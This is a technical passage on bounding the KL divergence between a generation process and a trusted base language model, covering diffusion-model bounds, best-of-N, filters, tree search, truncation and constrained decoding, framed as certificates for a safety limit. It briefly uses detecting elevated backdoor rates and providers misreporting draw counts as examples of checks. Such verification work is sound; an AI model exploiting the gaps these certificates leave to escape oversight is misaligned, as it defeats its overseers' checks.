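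The difference between two ELBOs doesn't bound the log ratio, because both are lower bounds. If Q's ELBO is 5 nats too low on average and P's is 2 nats too low, the estimated divergence is 3 nats too low. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes the ELBO as tight in practice, but that doesn't guarantee a bound. Subtracting P's ELBO from an upper bound on log q(x) is safe because the result is never below the true log ratio.

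Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, derive such an upper bound for reinforcement learning. Raising a lower bound on a good answer's probability must eventually raise the probability itself, but lowering a lower bound on a bad answer may leave its probability unchanged. They therefore lower an evidence upper bound (EUBO) for bad answers:

U(x) = (1/β) Σ log E( π(x_i | masked text)^β ) + C, summed over tokens,

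where π is the model's probability for the correct token and β is at least 1. The expectation is over random maskings in which token i is masked.

Wang and colleagues leave out the constant C because it does not affect the gradient, but a measurement of divergence has to include it. Their theorem makes C zero only if β is at least the number of tokens, and they used β values from 1 to 2. For 256 tokens, 128 evenly spaced steps and β = 1, C is 256² × log 128, or about 318,000 nats.

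The two-token text AA shows what can go wrong without the constant. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.5 at either position when both are masked, 0.9 at the first position when the second is already A, and 0.3 at the second position when the first is already A. No single joint distribution has these probabilities, but a network can still produce them. A sampler that fills the positions in random order writes AA with probability ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.30.

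| Quantity for the text AA | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exact log probability, random order | −1.204 |
| ELBO | −1.348 |
| EUBO without C, β = 1 | −1.273 |
| EUBO without C, β = 2 | −1.203 |
| Exact log probability, first position always first | −1.897 |

The supposed upper bound is below the true value with β = 1 but valid with β = 2, the number of tokens. For long texts, setting β to the number of tokens scores each token almost as if its masking were the most favourable one, which makes the bound loose. Estimates of the bound from a few maskings are also too low on average, because the logarithm is outside the expectation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

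Bounds computed from random maskings also apply only to a sampler that fills in positions in random order, whereas real samplers usually fill in the positions where the model is most confident. The last row of the table shows why this matters. A sampler that always started with the first position would generate AA with probability 0.15, and the ELBO would be well above the log of that probability.

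SPG did well as a training method. Wang and colleagues used it to fine-tune LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and got the best results with an equal mixture of the two bounds for bad answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are averages over outputs of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

| Task | Best earlier method, 256 tokens | SPG, 256 tokens | SPG with ELBO only, average | SPG, average |
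|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.4 | 40.0 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 52.3 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 69.9 |
| Sudoku | 67.0 | 94.0 | 82.4 | 90.0 |

The upper bound itself accounts for 1 to 8 points. On Countdown, masking texts in blocks, as the sampler does, mattered more, raising average accuracy from 62.8 to 69.9 percent.

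### Scoring the path of a masked model

The alternative is to score the path the sampler took. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, point out that at each step the model chooses a token for every masked position, then chooses which tokens to keep and masks the rest again. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of all these choices.

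Samplers usually choose which positions to keep deterministically, by taking the most confident predictions. Raajesh and colleagues need a gradient, so they replace this rule with a random draw that favours confident positions. The change would also help with measuring divergence. If Q's deterministic rule keeps position 3 where P's would keep position 7, P gives that path zero probability, and the path divergence is infinite even if the two models produce almost the same texts. A random draw avoids this problem because both models then give every order some probability.

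The output divergence is then at most the path divergence, as with continuous diffusion. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this inequality to bound sampling error. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the discrete counterpart of Girsanov's formula. If Q and P make a given change to the text at rates a and b respectively, that change contributes b − a + a·log(a/b) per unit of time. The path divergence is the total of these contributions over all possible changes and over time.

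Starting from the same LLaDA model, Raajesh and colleagues reached these accuracies on GSM8K, in percent:

| Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 78.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| Path, token choices only | 78.0 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Path, token and position choices | 81.0 | 85.9 | 87.1 |

Including the position choices added 2.3 to 3.0 points. The advantage over SPG is less certain at 256 tokens, because SPG's score of 83.9 comes from a rerun of its code, and Wang and colleagues had reported 86.1.

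To save time, Raajesh and colleagues merged the 128 steps of a 256-token text into 32 segments and scored only 12 of them. Their bound on the divergence between the exact and merged path distributions includes a term of 256 × log 5, or 412 nats. This evidently did not harm training, but the term is far too large for a safety limit. An evaluator should instead record the probability of every choice under both models.

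### Guessing how an output was produced

The path bound requires the two samplers to have matching hidden states. A planner that drafts and rewrites has no hidden states that match those of a base model that writes the answer directly. *AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) offers a method for such cases, developed to compare fast statistical algorithms with slow, trusted ones. The method records a sampler's internal random choices, the trace u, and adds an auxiliary sampler r(u; x) that takes an output x and samples a trace that could have produced it.

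If the latent variable u is drawn from a proposal distribution r(u; x), the ratio q(u, x)/r(u; x) is an unbiased estimate of the output density q(x). Its mean over u is Σ r(u; x) · q(u, x)/r(u; x) = Σ q(u, x) = q(x).

If we run Q and keep both the output x and the true trace u that produced it, r(u; x)/q(u, x) is an unbiased estimate of 1/q(x). For a given x, the trace has the distribution q(u | x) = q(u, x)/q(x), so the mean of the estimate is Σ_u r(u; x)/q(x) = 1/q(x).

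The log of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. In expectation, the log of an unbiased estimate of q(x) is therefore a lower bound on log q(x), and minus the log of an unbiased estimate of 1/q(x) is an upper bound.

Suppose a planner picks one of two drafts with equal probability. The first leads to the final text x with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.02, so q(x) is 0.21. The auxiliary sampler picks each draft with probability 0.5.

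| | First draft | Second draft | Mean | Mean bound on log q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimate, guessed draft | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −2.41 |
| Reciprocal estimate, true draft | 2.5 | 50 | 4.76 | −1.06 |

The true value is log 0.21, or −1.56. The bounds would be exact if r matched the real probabilities of the drafts given x, which are 95 and 5 percent.

To compare Q with P, AIDE follows these steps:

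1. Run Q and record the output x and its trace.
2. Use the trace to estimate log q(x) from above.
3. Guess how P could have produced x, and use the guess to estimate log p(x) from below.
4. Subtract, and average over many runs of Q.
5. Repeat with Q and P swapped, and add the two averages.

The result is, in expectation, an upper bound on the symmetrized divergence, KL(Q||P) + KL(P||Q). Averaging several guesses for each output tightens the bound. Adding both directions cancels unknown constant factors in the densities. If there are no such factors, the first four steps bound KL(Q||P) alone, the direction needed for a safety limit.

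For a planner built on a base model with computable logprobs, step 3 needs no guess, and the bound is

KL(Q||P) ≤ E( log q(u, x) − log r(u; x) − log p(x) ).

Here u consists of the drafts and criticisms, and r could be a language model that reconstructs them from the final text. The bound exceeds the true divergence by the average of KL( q(u | x) || r(u; x) ). If the discarded drafts total 1,000 tokens and r's predictions are 0.1 nats per token worse than ideal, the excess is 100 nats. The earlier path bound is the special case where r is the base's own distribution of hidden paths given x.

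### From an expected bound to a certificate

AIDE's guarantee concerns the mean of the estimate, and the estimate from any single run can be too low. In the example with two drafts, 5 percent of the runs that produce x come from the second draft, and in those runs the estimate of log q(x) is −3.91 instead of −1.56. As with any other average, a certificate would require a known bound on the tails of these estimates, which Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka do not provide.

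The bound can also be very loose. AIDE's estimates were good for sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps many candidates and repeatedly discards the unlikely ones. They were poor for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a long series of random changes to one candidate. As the chain ran longer, its true divergence from the target fell to zero, but AIDE's estimate stayed large. The standard auxiliary sampler runs the chain backwards as if it had always been near its target, so the error is roughly the divergence between the chain's starting distribution and the target. A chain that started 50 nats away would still appear at least about 50 nats away after converging.

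A better auxiliary sampler may itself have an intractable density. Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2022), in *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables*, add another sampler to infer the first one's hidden choices, and repeat this until a layer has a computable density. Each layer adds error to the bound. They tested this on MCMC chains with learned backward steps. With a single layer, the bound started to worsen after 15 to 25 steps because the backward errors accumulated. When they used sequential Monte Carlo to sample the path and another layer to score the samples, the bound kept improving as the chain grew.

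The choice of sampler can change the estimate by tens of thousands of nats. Lew and colleagues estimated the log probability of a set of hospital records under a model of typing errors. A standard sequential Monte Carlo method gave −40,239 nats on average, and their recursive method gave −13,851. Both estimates of the probability are unbiased, so their logarithms are too low on average, and the standard method's average must have been at least 26,000 nats too low. Underestimating log p(x) by that much would raise the bound on the divergence by the same amount.

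## Can the way an output was selected bound the divergence?

Suppose a planner samples 16 drafts from a language model, compares them and returns one. The probability of the returned text is intractable because it depends on which draft the planner would choose from every possible set. But the divergence from the base model is at most log 16, or 2.77 nats, however the planner chooses.

### The log N argument

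Let X_1, …, X_N be the drafts, each with distribution P, and let J be the number of the draft that the process returns. For any set A of outputs,

Q(A) = Σ Pr( X_j ∈ A and J = j ) ≤ Σ Pr( X_j ∈ A ) = N·P(A).

When a selector returns one of N draws from P, no output can be more than N times as likely under the resulting distribution Q as under P. The log density ratio therefore never exceeds log N, and neither does its average, so KL(Q||P) ≤ log N. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) states the bound for independent draws, but its proof uses only the distribution of each draw on its own. Dependent draws can reach log N exactly. If the base picks one of 16 outputs with equal probability, and the 16 draws are arranged to always cover all 16 outputs, a selector can return the same output every time, which gives a divergence of log 16.

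The argument requires no densities and no samples from Q. It also caps every ratio of Q to P, so an event with probability 0.001 under P has probability at most 0.016 after any choice among 16 drafts. The claim that a planner chooses among 16 base drafts can therefore be tested. If 0.1 percent of the base's programs contain backdoors and 5 percent of the planner's do, the claim is false.

### The sharper bound for best-of-N

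Best-of-N sampling draws N independent outputs from the base and returns the one with the highest score, usually from a reward model. Its divergence satisfies

KL(Q||P) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

To see why, let v be the percentile of an output's score among base outputs, with ties broken at random. Under P, v is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N percentiles is below v with probability v^N, so its density is N v^(N−1). The divergence between the two distributions of v is

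∫ N v^(N−1) log( N v^(N−1) ) dv = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the mean of log v under that density is −1/N. Given v, both processes produce the output in the same way, so by the data-processing inequality the outputs can't diverge more than the percentiles do.

| N | log N | log N − (N − 1)/N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |

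The sharper bound also holds for any other way of choosing among N independent draws. If a set A of outputs has base probability a, all N draws fall outside A with probability (1 − a)^N, so no selection rule can return an output in A with probability greater than 1 − (1 − a)^N. If scores never tie, best-of-N reaches this limit for every a when A is the set of top-scoring outputs with total base probability a. No rule can therefore concentrate the output more than best-of-N does, and the most concentrated distribution has the largest divergence.

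The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had long treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 2^(−N), so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. The formula is too high here because it assumes that each percentile is a different output, when each output actually covers half of the percentiles. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs have the same score.

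How far the formula overshoots the true divergence depends on how often base draws repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2N(N − 1) Σ p(x)², where the sum is the probability that two base draws are identical. If one pair of draws in 100,000 is identical, the gap at N = 16 is at most 0.005 nats. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because they rarely repeat. The gap is large when the best output is common. If that output has base probability ε, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε) once N is well above 1/ε, and the gap then grows like log(Nε). In their tests of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the formula was loose even at about 20 draws for prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

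### Estimating the divergence of best-of-N

If we can compute the base probability of the returned output, we can often improve on the formula. Call that probability ε. Beirami and colleagues propose the estimate

d(ε) = (1 − ε)^N ( log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N ) + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) log( (1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε ).

It treats the returned output as the best one. The first term applies the percentile formula to everything below that output, and the second is the output's exact contribution to the divergence if it is the best. If ε is replaced by the probability of the true best output, d is a proven upper bound, but the best output can't be identified from a single run. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of d over returned outputs is also an upper bound, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

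They do prove that the average of a simpler quantity, log( (1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε ), is an upper bound. Here are both for best-of-4 in the three-output example, where P is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), if A has the highest score and C the lowest:

| Returned output | Probability under best-of-4 | d(ε) | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.590 | 0.626 | 1.082 |
| B | 0.347 | 0.602 | 0.929 |
| C | 0.063 | 0.499 | 0.629 |
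| Mean | | 0.610 | 1.001 |

The true divergence is 0.560 nats and the formula gives 0.636. The simpler bound is loose here, but it is useful when N is large and outputs repeat.

One of the paper's examples has five outputs. The best has probability 0.0001, and the other four are equally likely. At N = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true divergence is 1.82. The average of d is also 1.82, and the average of the simpler bound is 1.91. However, d varies widely between runs. It is 1.39 in the roughly 90 percent of runs that return a common output, and 5.91 in the rest, which return the best one.

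d always lies between zero and the formula's value, which limits its variance. Beirami and colleagues conclude that averaging about log N × log(1/δ) runs gives a standard deviation below δ. That is too few runs to guarantee this, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. For N = 16, the standard deviation of one run can be as high as 0.92 nats, so guaranteeing a standard deviation of 0.01 nats for the average takes about 8,400 runs.

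### Filters, quantiles and rejection sampling

A filter discards outputs that fail a test and redraws until one passes. If a share α of base outputs pass, each passing output becomes 1/α times as likely, so the divergence is exactly log(1/α). This depends only on the pass rate, however complicated the test is.

We can measure the pass rate α with samples from the base alone. If 100 of 1,000 base outputs pass, Hoeffding's inequality implies that α is at least 5.2 percent, with 99 percent confidence. This certifies a divergence of at most 2.96 nats, provided nobody tuned the test on those samples. Other upper bounds need assumptions about unseen outputs, but this one needs only knowledge of the selection rule.

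Beirami and colleagues show that the number of draws until one passes, M, also gives an unbiased estimate of log(1/α), which is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw passes. Averaging log M instead would give too low a figure. With a pass rate of one half, it would give 0.51 nats, while the divergence is 0.69.

If a system keeps making independent draws until a stopping rule is met, the log N bound holds with N replaced by E(M), where M is the number of draws. Whether the system makes the j-th draw depends only on the earlier draws, so the j-th draw adds at most Pr(M ≥ j)·P(A) to Q(A). Summing over j gives Q(A) ≤ E(M)·P(A), so the divergence is at most log E(M).

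A selector can also accept draws at random, with a probability s(x) that depends on the output. If it accepts a share ρ of base draws overall, then q(x) = p(x)s(x)/ρ, and

KL(Q||P) = log(1/ρ) + E_Q( log s(x) ) ≤ log(1/ρ),

since s(x) is at most 1. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives this one-line proof and extends it to selection among whole batches. If a provider publishes one batch of 100 independent outputs in every ten, the published batch may diverge by 2.30 nats, but an output picked at random from it diverges by at most 0.023.

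Quantilizers and rejection sampling are both special cases. A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction α accepts everything above a cutoff and, if there are ties at the cutoff, some of the tied outputs. Its divergence is at most log(1/α), with equality when it doesn't have to split a tie. In the three-output example, the top tenth is all output A, which has base probability 0.2, so the divergence is log 5 (1.61 nats), below the bound of log 10 (2.30 nats). Rejection sampling samples from a target distribution q by accepting x with probability q(x)/(C·p(x)), where C is at least as large as every ratio q(x)/p(x). It accepts 1/C of the draws, so the divergence is at most log C.

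At the same divergence from the base distribution, best-of-N scores higher than a fresh base output more often than redrawing until the score reaches a threshold does. With 16 draws and no ties, best-of-N diverges by 1.84 nats and scores higher 94 percent of the time. A threshold with the same divergence would do so 92 percent of the time, but it would need only about six draws on average.

### Soft selection

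The selector is often random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks candidate i with probability λ_i proportional to e^(β·r_i), where r_i is the candidate's reward and β sets how strongly reward counts. As N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, which is the base reweighted by e^(β·r). The divergence between the output and tilted distributions shrinks like 1/N.

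The selection probabilities themselves give a bound. Compare the selector with one that picks uniformly from the same candidates, whose output is just an ordinary draw from P. For a given set of candidates, the divergence between the two picks is log N − H(λ), where H(λ) = −Σ λ_i log λ_i is the entropy of the choice. By the chain rule and the data-processing inequality,

KL(Q||P) ≤ E( log N − H(λ) ).

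A deterministic selector has zero entropy, so the bound is again log N. A selector that picks uniformly at random among the k best candidates has entropy log k, which lowers the bound to log(N/k). Picking this way among the best 10 of 100 drafts therefore gives a divergence of at most log 10. If the selector picks among four candidates with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound is 0.11 nats.

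*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves this bound for soft best-of-N and shows that it can't be very loose when N is large. The bound never exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by more than log 2, and a numerical search in the paper suggests that the largest excess is closer to 0.15 nats. The actual divergence of soft best-of-N never exceeds the tilted distribution's.

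*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier bound that uses only the range of the rewards. If the rewards lie between 0 and R, the divergence is at most log( N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βR)) ). This bound can be much looser than the entropy bound. Suppose half of all base outputs have reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and β is 12. With 1,000 candidates, the range bound is 6.90 nats, while the entropy bound is about 0.69 nats, which is nearly exact.

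The entropy bound is an average over sets of candidates, so we have to estimate it. Each set's value lies between 0 and log N, so we can bound the estimation error with Hoeffding's inequality. For N = 16, 1,000 sets give a margin of 0.13 nats at 99 percent confidence. The resulting certificate requires no output probabilities. In tests by Phan and colleagues, the average over 16 sets was usually above the true divergence, and the average over 64 sets was close to its expected value.

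### Selecting at every step

Many search methods choose repeatedly before the output is complete. In blockwise best-of-N, the model writes N versions of the next block of tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Given the text so far, each choice adds at most log N − (N − 1)/N to the divergence, and the chain rule lets us sum these contributions. Beirami and colleagues therefore bound the total divergence by that amount times the expected number of blocks.

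A 512-token text in blocks of 16 tokens has 32 blocks. With 16 candidates for each block, the bound is 58.7 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for choosing among 16 complete texts. Log 512, or 6.2 nats, is not a valid bound even though the search generates only 512 blocks, because there are 16^32 possible ways to combine blocks into a text.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports bounds of this kind for blocks of 16 tokens. The bounds rise from 2.87 nats with two candidates per block to 9.43 with four, 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with 16. *CoDe* (2025) applies the same calculation to image generators that select among partly denoised images.

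Some methods reweight the next-token probabilities instead of drawing candidates. If they multiply each probability by e^(value/β), with values between 0 and B, and then rescale, the log ratio of a token's new probability to its original one is at most B/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives the resulting divergence bound of TB/β for T tokens. With B/β = 1, the bound for a 500-token text is 500 nats.

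### Beam search and tree search

Beirami and colleagues describe blockwise selection as a simple form of tree search and beam search. But the blockwise bound assumes that each choice is final and depends only on the candidates for that step, so it can fail when a tree search looks ahead. Suppose a search draws two first blocks and two continuations of each, then returns the best of the four texts. If the score depends only on the second block, this is best-of-4, with a divergence of up to 0.64 nats. That exceeds the blockwise bound for two steps with two candidates each, which is 0.39 nats.

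The log N argument still works. Imagine the whole tree, with N continuations at every node and T levels. It has N^T complete paths. They aren't independent, because many of them share a beginning, but each path on its own is an ordinary draw from P. Any rule that returns one of them therefore has a divergence of at most T log N. We can subtract almost 1 nat from this. Shared beginnings make it more likely that all the paths miss a given set than if they were independent, so the formula for N^T independent draws also applies:

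KL(Q||P) ≤ T log N − 1 + N^(−T).

For 32 levels and 16 continuations per node, the bound is 87.7 nats. It covers searches that explore only part of the tree and choose where to look next based on what they have found, as long as they never draw more than N continuations of the same node. The bound depends on the number of possible paths, so finishing a beam search with four texts doesn't justify a bound of log 4.

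However, the candidates must be drawn from the base model. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), standard beam search considers every possible next token for each text it keeps, and draws candidates from the base model only if the vocabulary is too large to enumerate. With full enumeration, even a token with a base probability of one in a billion is always a candidate. Choosing it adds 20.7 nats of divergence, even if the vocabulary has only two tokens. Removing duplicates and redrawing until all candidates differ causes the same problem, because it includes rare tokens far more often than the base model would.

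### What has to be true of the draws

All the bounds on selection from N candidates assume that each candidate is drawn from P, with the same prompt, temperature and truncation as the base. If a planner reads the first draft and then asks for "a different approach", the next draft is no longer drawn from P.

A selector's output can diverge far from P even when its candidates come from a distribution P′ that is close to P on average. Suppose one in a thousand outputs sampled from P′ has a log ratio of 1,000 nats relative to P, so P′ diverges from P by about 1 nat. A selector that picks such an output whenever one appears among its 1,000 candidates will return one 63 percent of the time, which raises the divergence above 630 nats. If instead no output is more than c times as likely under P′ as under P, a selector with N candidates diverges from P by at most log N + log c.

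The count must also include every draw that could have become the output, even those discarded before the official selection began. Because the bound is logarithmic in the count, small omissions are fairly harmless, and leaving out nine tenths of the draws understates the bound by 2.30 nats. But if a provider reports 16 draws after making 16,000, the true bound is 9.68 nats instead of 2.77. A verifier can't tell from the output alone how many draws there were, so they need separate evidence that the count is complete and that the draws came from the base distribution.

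Finally, the selector must return the chosen draft unchanged. If a planner rewrites even one sentence of it, the base may almost never produce the resulting text, and the bound applies only to the draft before the rewrite. By the data-processing inequality, a fixed formatting step cannot increase the divergence if the base's outputs go through it as well.

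## When is the divergence infinite, and what should be reported instead?

KL(Q||P) is infinite if the process can produce even one output that the base cannot, however rarely. A sample will usually miss a rare output like this, so a finite estimate is no evidence that the divergence is finite.

With language models, infinite divergence usually comes from the sampler. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so an untruncated model can produce any text, but truncation, zero temperature and format rules set some probabilities to exactly zero.

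### Truncation

Suppose Q is P with truncation added. At each step the sampler keeps a set of tokens with total probability α under P and divides their probabilities by α, which adds log(1/α) nats to KL(Q‖P). Top-p with a threshold of 0.95 adds at most 0.051 nats per token, or 103 nats over 2,000 tokens. Top-k truncation, which keeps the k most likely tokens, has no such cap. If k is 20 and P spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the step adds log 50, or 3.9 nats.

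Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, sampled from a 2-billion-parameter model with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. Truncation kept 0.99 of the probability on average, so the truncated model diverges from the untruncated one by at least 0.01 nats per token, or about 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

If only the base P is truncated, the divergence is infinite. If Q puts 1 percent of its probability outside the base's kept set at every step, only 0.7 percent of 500-token texts from Q contain no discarded tokens.

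Truncating both models doesn't solve the problem, because they may keep different sets of tokens. Let P be (0.5, 0.301, 0.199) and Q be (0.5, 0.299, 0.201), which are only 0.00002 nats apart. With a top-p threshold of 0.8, P keeps two tokens and Q keeps all three, so the divergence of Q from P becomes infinite. This can happen even when both models have identical weights. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the kept set in their training engine, about 0.06 percent of sampled tokens fell outside it because of numerical differences. At that rate, about 70 percent of 2,000-token texts would contain such a token, and an evaluator who scored them with the training engine would get an infinite divergence.

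### Temperature

Any temperature above zero leaves every token possible, so the cost of a step is finite in both directions. At zero, the sampler always picks the likeliest token. Here are the divergences for one token with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1:

| Lower temperature | Q has it, P is at 1 (nats) | P has it, Q is at 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 0.659 | 2.34 |
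| 0.01 | 0.693 | 32.6 |
| 0 | 0.693 | Infinite |

A process at temperature zero produces a single text x*, so its divergence is −log p(x*), which is finite but grows with the length of the text. A base at temperature zero makes the divergence infinite unless the process always produces the same text as the base. At temperatures just above zero, the values in the last column grow in proportion to 1/T, so a limit on divergence from a base at very low temperature nearly requires the process to produce the same text as the base.

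### Constrained decoding

Programs that call a language model often need its output in a fixed format, such as JSON or a database query. Constrained decoding guarantees this by masking, at each step, every token that would make a valid output impossible, and rescaling the rest. This is truncation with a different kept set, so

KL(Q||P) = E( Σ log(1/α) ), summed over steps, with the text drawn from Q.

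Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum the projection tax. The alternative is true conditioning: draw whole texts from P and discard the invalid ones, which costs log(1/P(valid)). Write P_valid for the resulting distribution. For any process that produces only valid outputs,

KL(Q||P) = log(1/P(valid)) + KL(Q||P_valid),

because p(x) is P(valid) times p_valid(x) for every valid x. The last term is the distortion that masking adds. It can't be negative, so no method that guarantees the format can cost less than conditioning.

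*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five-bit strings. The base gives all 32 strings equal probability, and 17 are valid: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

| | Probability of 00000 | Probability of each string starting with 1 | Divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0.63 |
| Masking | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1.39 |

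Both first bits can lead to a valid string, so the mask has no effect at the first step. After a 0, the mask removes half the probability at each of the four remaining steps, and each step adds log 2 to the divergence. The first bit is 0 half the time, so the divergence is 1.39 nats, 0.75 more than with conditioning.

Conditioning makes no string more than 1.9 times as likely as before, but masking makes 00000 sixteen times as likely. With 101 bits instead of five, the KL divergence from the base would be 0.69 nats for conditioning and 34.7 for masking. The bound on a filter that discards invalid outputs therefore doesn't apply to constrained decoding, even when both enforce the same rule.

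In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that masking matches conditioning at a step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid output. If the rule were that the last bit must be 0, for example, both methods would diverge from the base distribution by 0.69 nats. They also bound the distortion of a single step by the log of the ratio of the largest of these chances to the smallest. In the five-bit example the chances are 1 and 1/16, so the bound is 2.77 nats, while the actual distortion is 0.75. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) distinguishes the same two distributions for speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and another checks them.

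### Measured distortions and corrections

Masking can produce outputs that were very unlikely under the model. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to complete a call to the PyTorch library that computes the rank of a matrix. The model assigned 57 percent probability to "matrix_rank", which the current version no longer has, and 19 percent to the correct "linalg.matrix_rank". The mask had to allow the opening "matrix", because "matrix_power" is a valid name. After "matrix_", over 99 percent of the probability was on "rank", which the mask forbade. Masking it raised the probability of "matrix_power", which does something else, from 0.2 percent to 57.7 percent.

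Özgü and colleagues measured distortions of 0.006 to 0.522 nats on 14 small grammars for logical formulas. These figures are for KL(P_valid||Q), but a safety limit requires KL(Q||P_valid). They also cover only the valid texts among 1,000 outputs of the unmasked model, so they can miss outputs that masking makes common. In the 101-bit example, the string of zeros would almost certainly be missing from the sample, and this method would report zero distortion even though KL(Q||P_valid) is 34 nats.

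The correction is a small model that uses the state of the grammar-checking software to predict each token's chance of leading to a valid output. Multiplying the masked probabilities by this prediction lowered the average divergence from 0.165 to 0.038 nats, with no loss of speed. On one of four database queries, though, plain masking was closer to the target.

Li and colleagues instead let the sampler revise earlier tokens when the mask removes most of the probability after a prefix. In a test on names that had changed between library versions, this raised one model's accuracy from 11 to 51 percent. Across four sets of problems, the average KL(Q||P) fell from 11.46 to 9.97 nats. Both figures include the unknown term log(1/P(valid)), so only their difference of 1.5 nats measures the reduction in distortion.

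*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact correction. Ye and colleagues accept a masked draft with probability equal to the product of its kept probabilities α, and otherwise start again. A draft's probability under masking times this product is p(x), so accepted drafts follow P_valid. But the acceptance rate is P(valid), so this takes as many drafts on average as discarding invalid texts does. To limit the number of drafts, they stop after a fixed number of rejections and choose among new drafts in proportion to their products, which leaves some distortion.

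An evaluator can also estimate the distortion from the same products. Their average over masked drafts estimates P(valid), and the average of −Σ log α estimates the full divergence. In the five-bit example, the product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the other strings, and the average is 17/32, which equals P(valid). With few drafts, the estimated distortion is too low on average because it uses the log of a sample mean, which is itself too low on average.

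Reddy and colleagues reduce the projection tax by having the model write an unconstrained draft before the formatted answer. On school mathematics problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15 to 39 percent. They measure the tax relative to the model after it has read the draft, but the divergence from the original base is still at least log(1/P(valid)).

Much of that divergence may come from fixed formatting. Le (2026, *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*) excludes the divergence from a forced field name and compares only the values that follow it, with and without the mask. If the score lies between 0 and 1, the mask changes its average by at most √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 0.1. This comparison doesn't measure the influence of the name itself. When Le replaced the name "steps"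 with an instruction to reason step by step, one model's accuracy rose from 81 to 89 percent and another's fell from 60 to 48.

### Finite substitutes

The worst way to handle an output with an infinite log ratio is to drop it and average the rest. Suppose Q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and P is Q truncated to its first two tokens and renormalized, (0.625, 0.375, 0). The log ratio is −0.223 for both remaining tokens, so the average is negative even though the divergence is infinite.

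Smoothing replaces P with (1 − ε)P + εB, where B is a broad distribution, such as the untruncated model. In this example, the smoothed divergence is 0.74 nats with ε = 0.01 and 2.58 nats with ε = 0.000001. Each tenfold cut in ε adds 0.46 nats, so the result can depend more on ε than on the process. Smoothing also hides the difference between outputs the base never produces and those it rarely produces. If a developer deliberately removed an output from the base, the smoothed base can produce it again.

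A skewed divergence mixes Q into the base, as in KL(Q||(1 − λ)P + λQ). The density ratio then cannot exceed 1/λ, so the divergence is at most log(1/λ). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the divergences of Q and P from their equal mixture. It is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, and in the example above it is 0.075.

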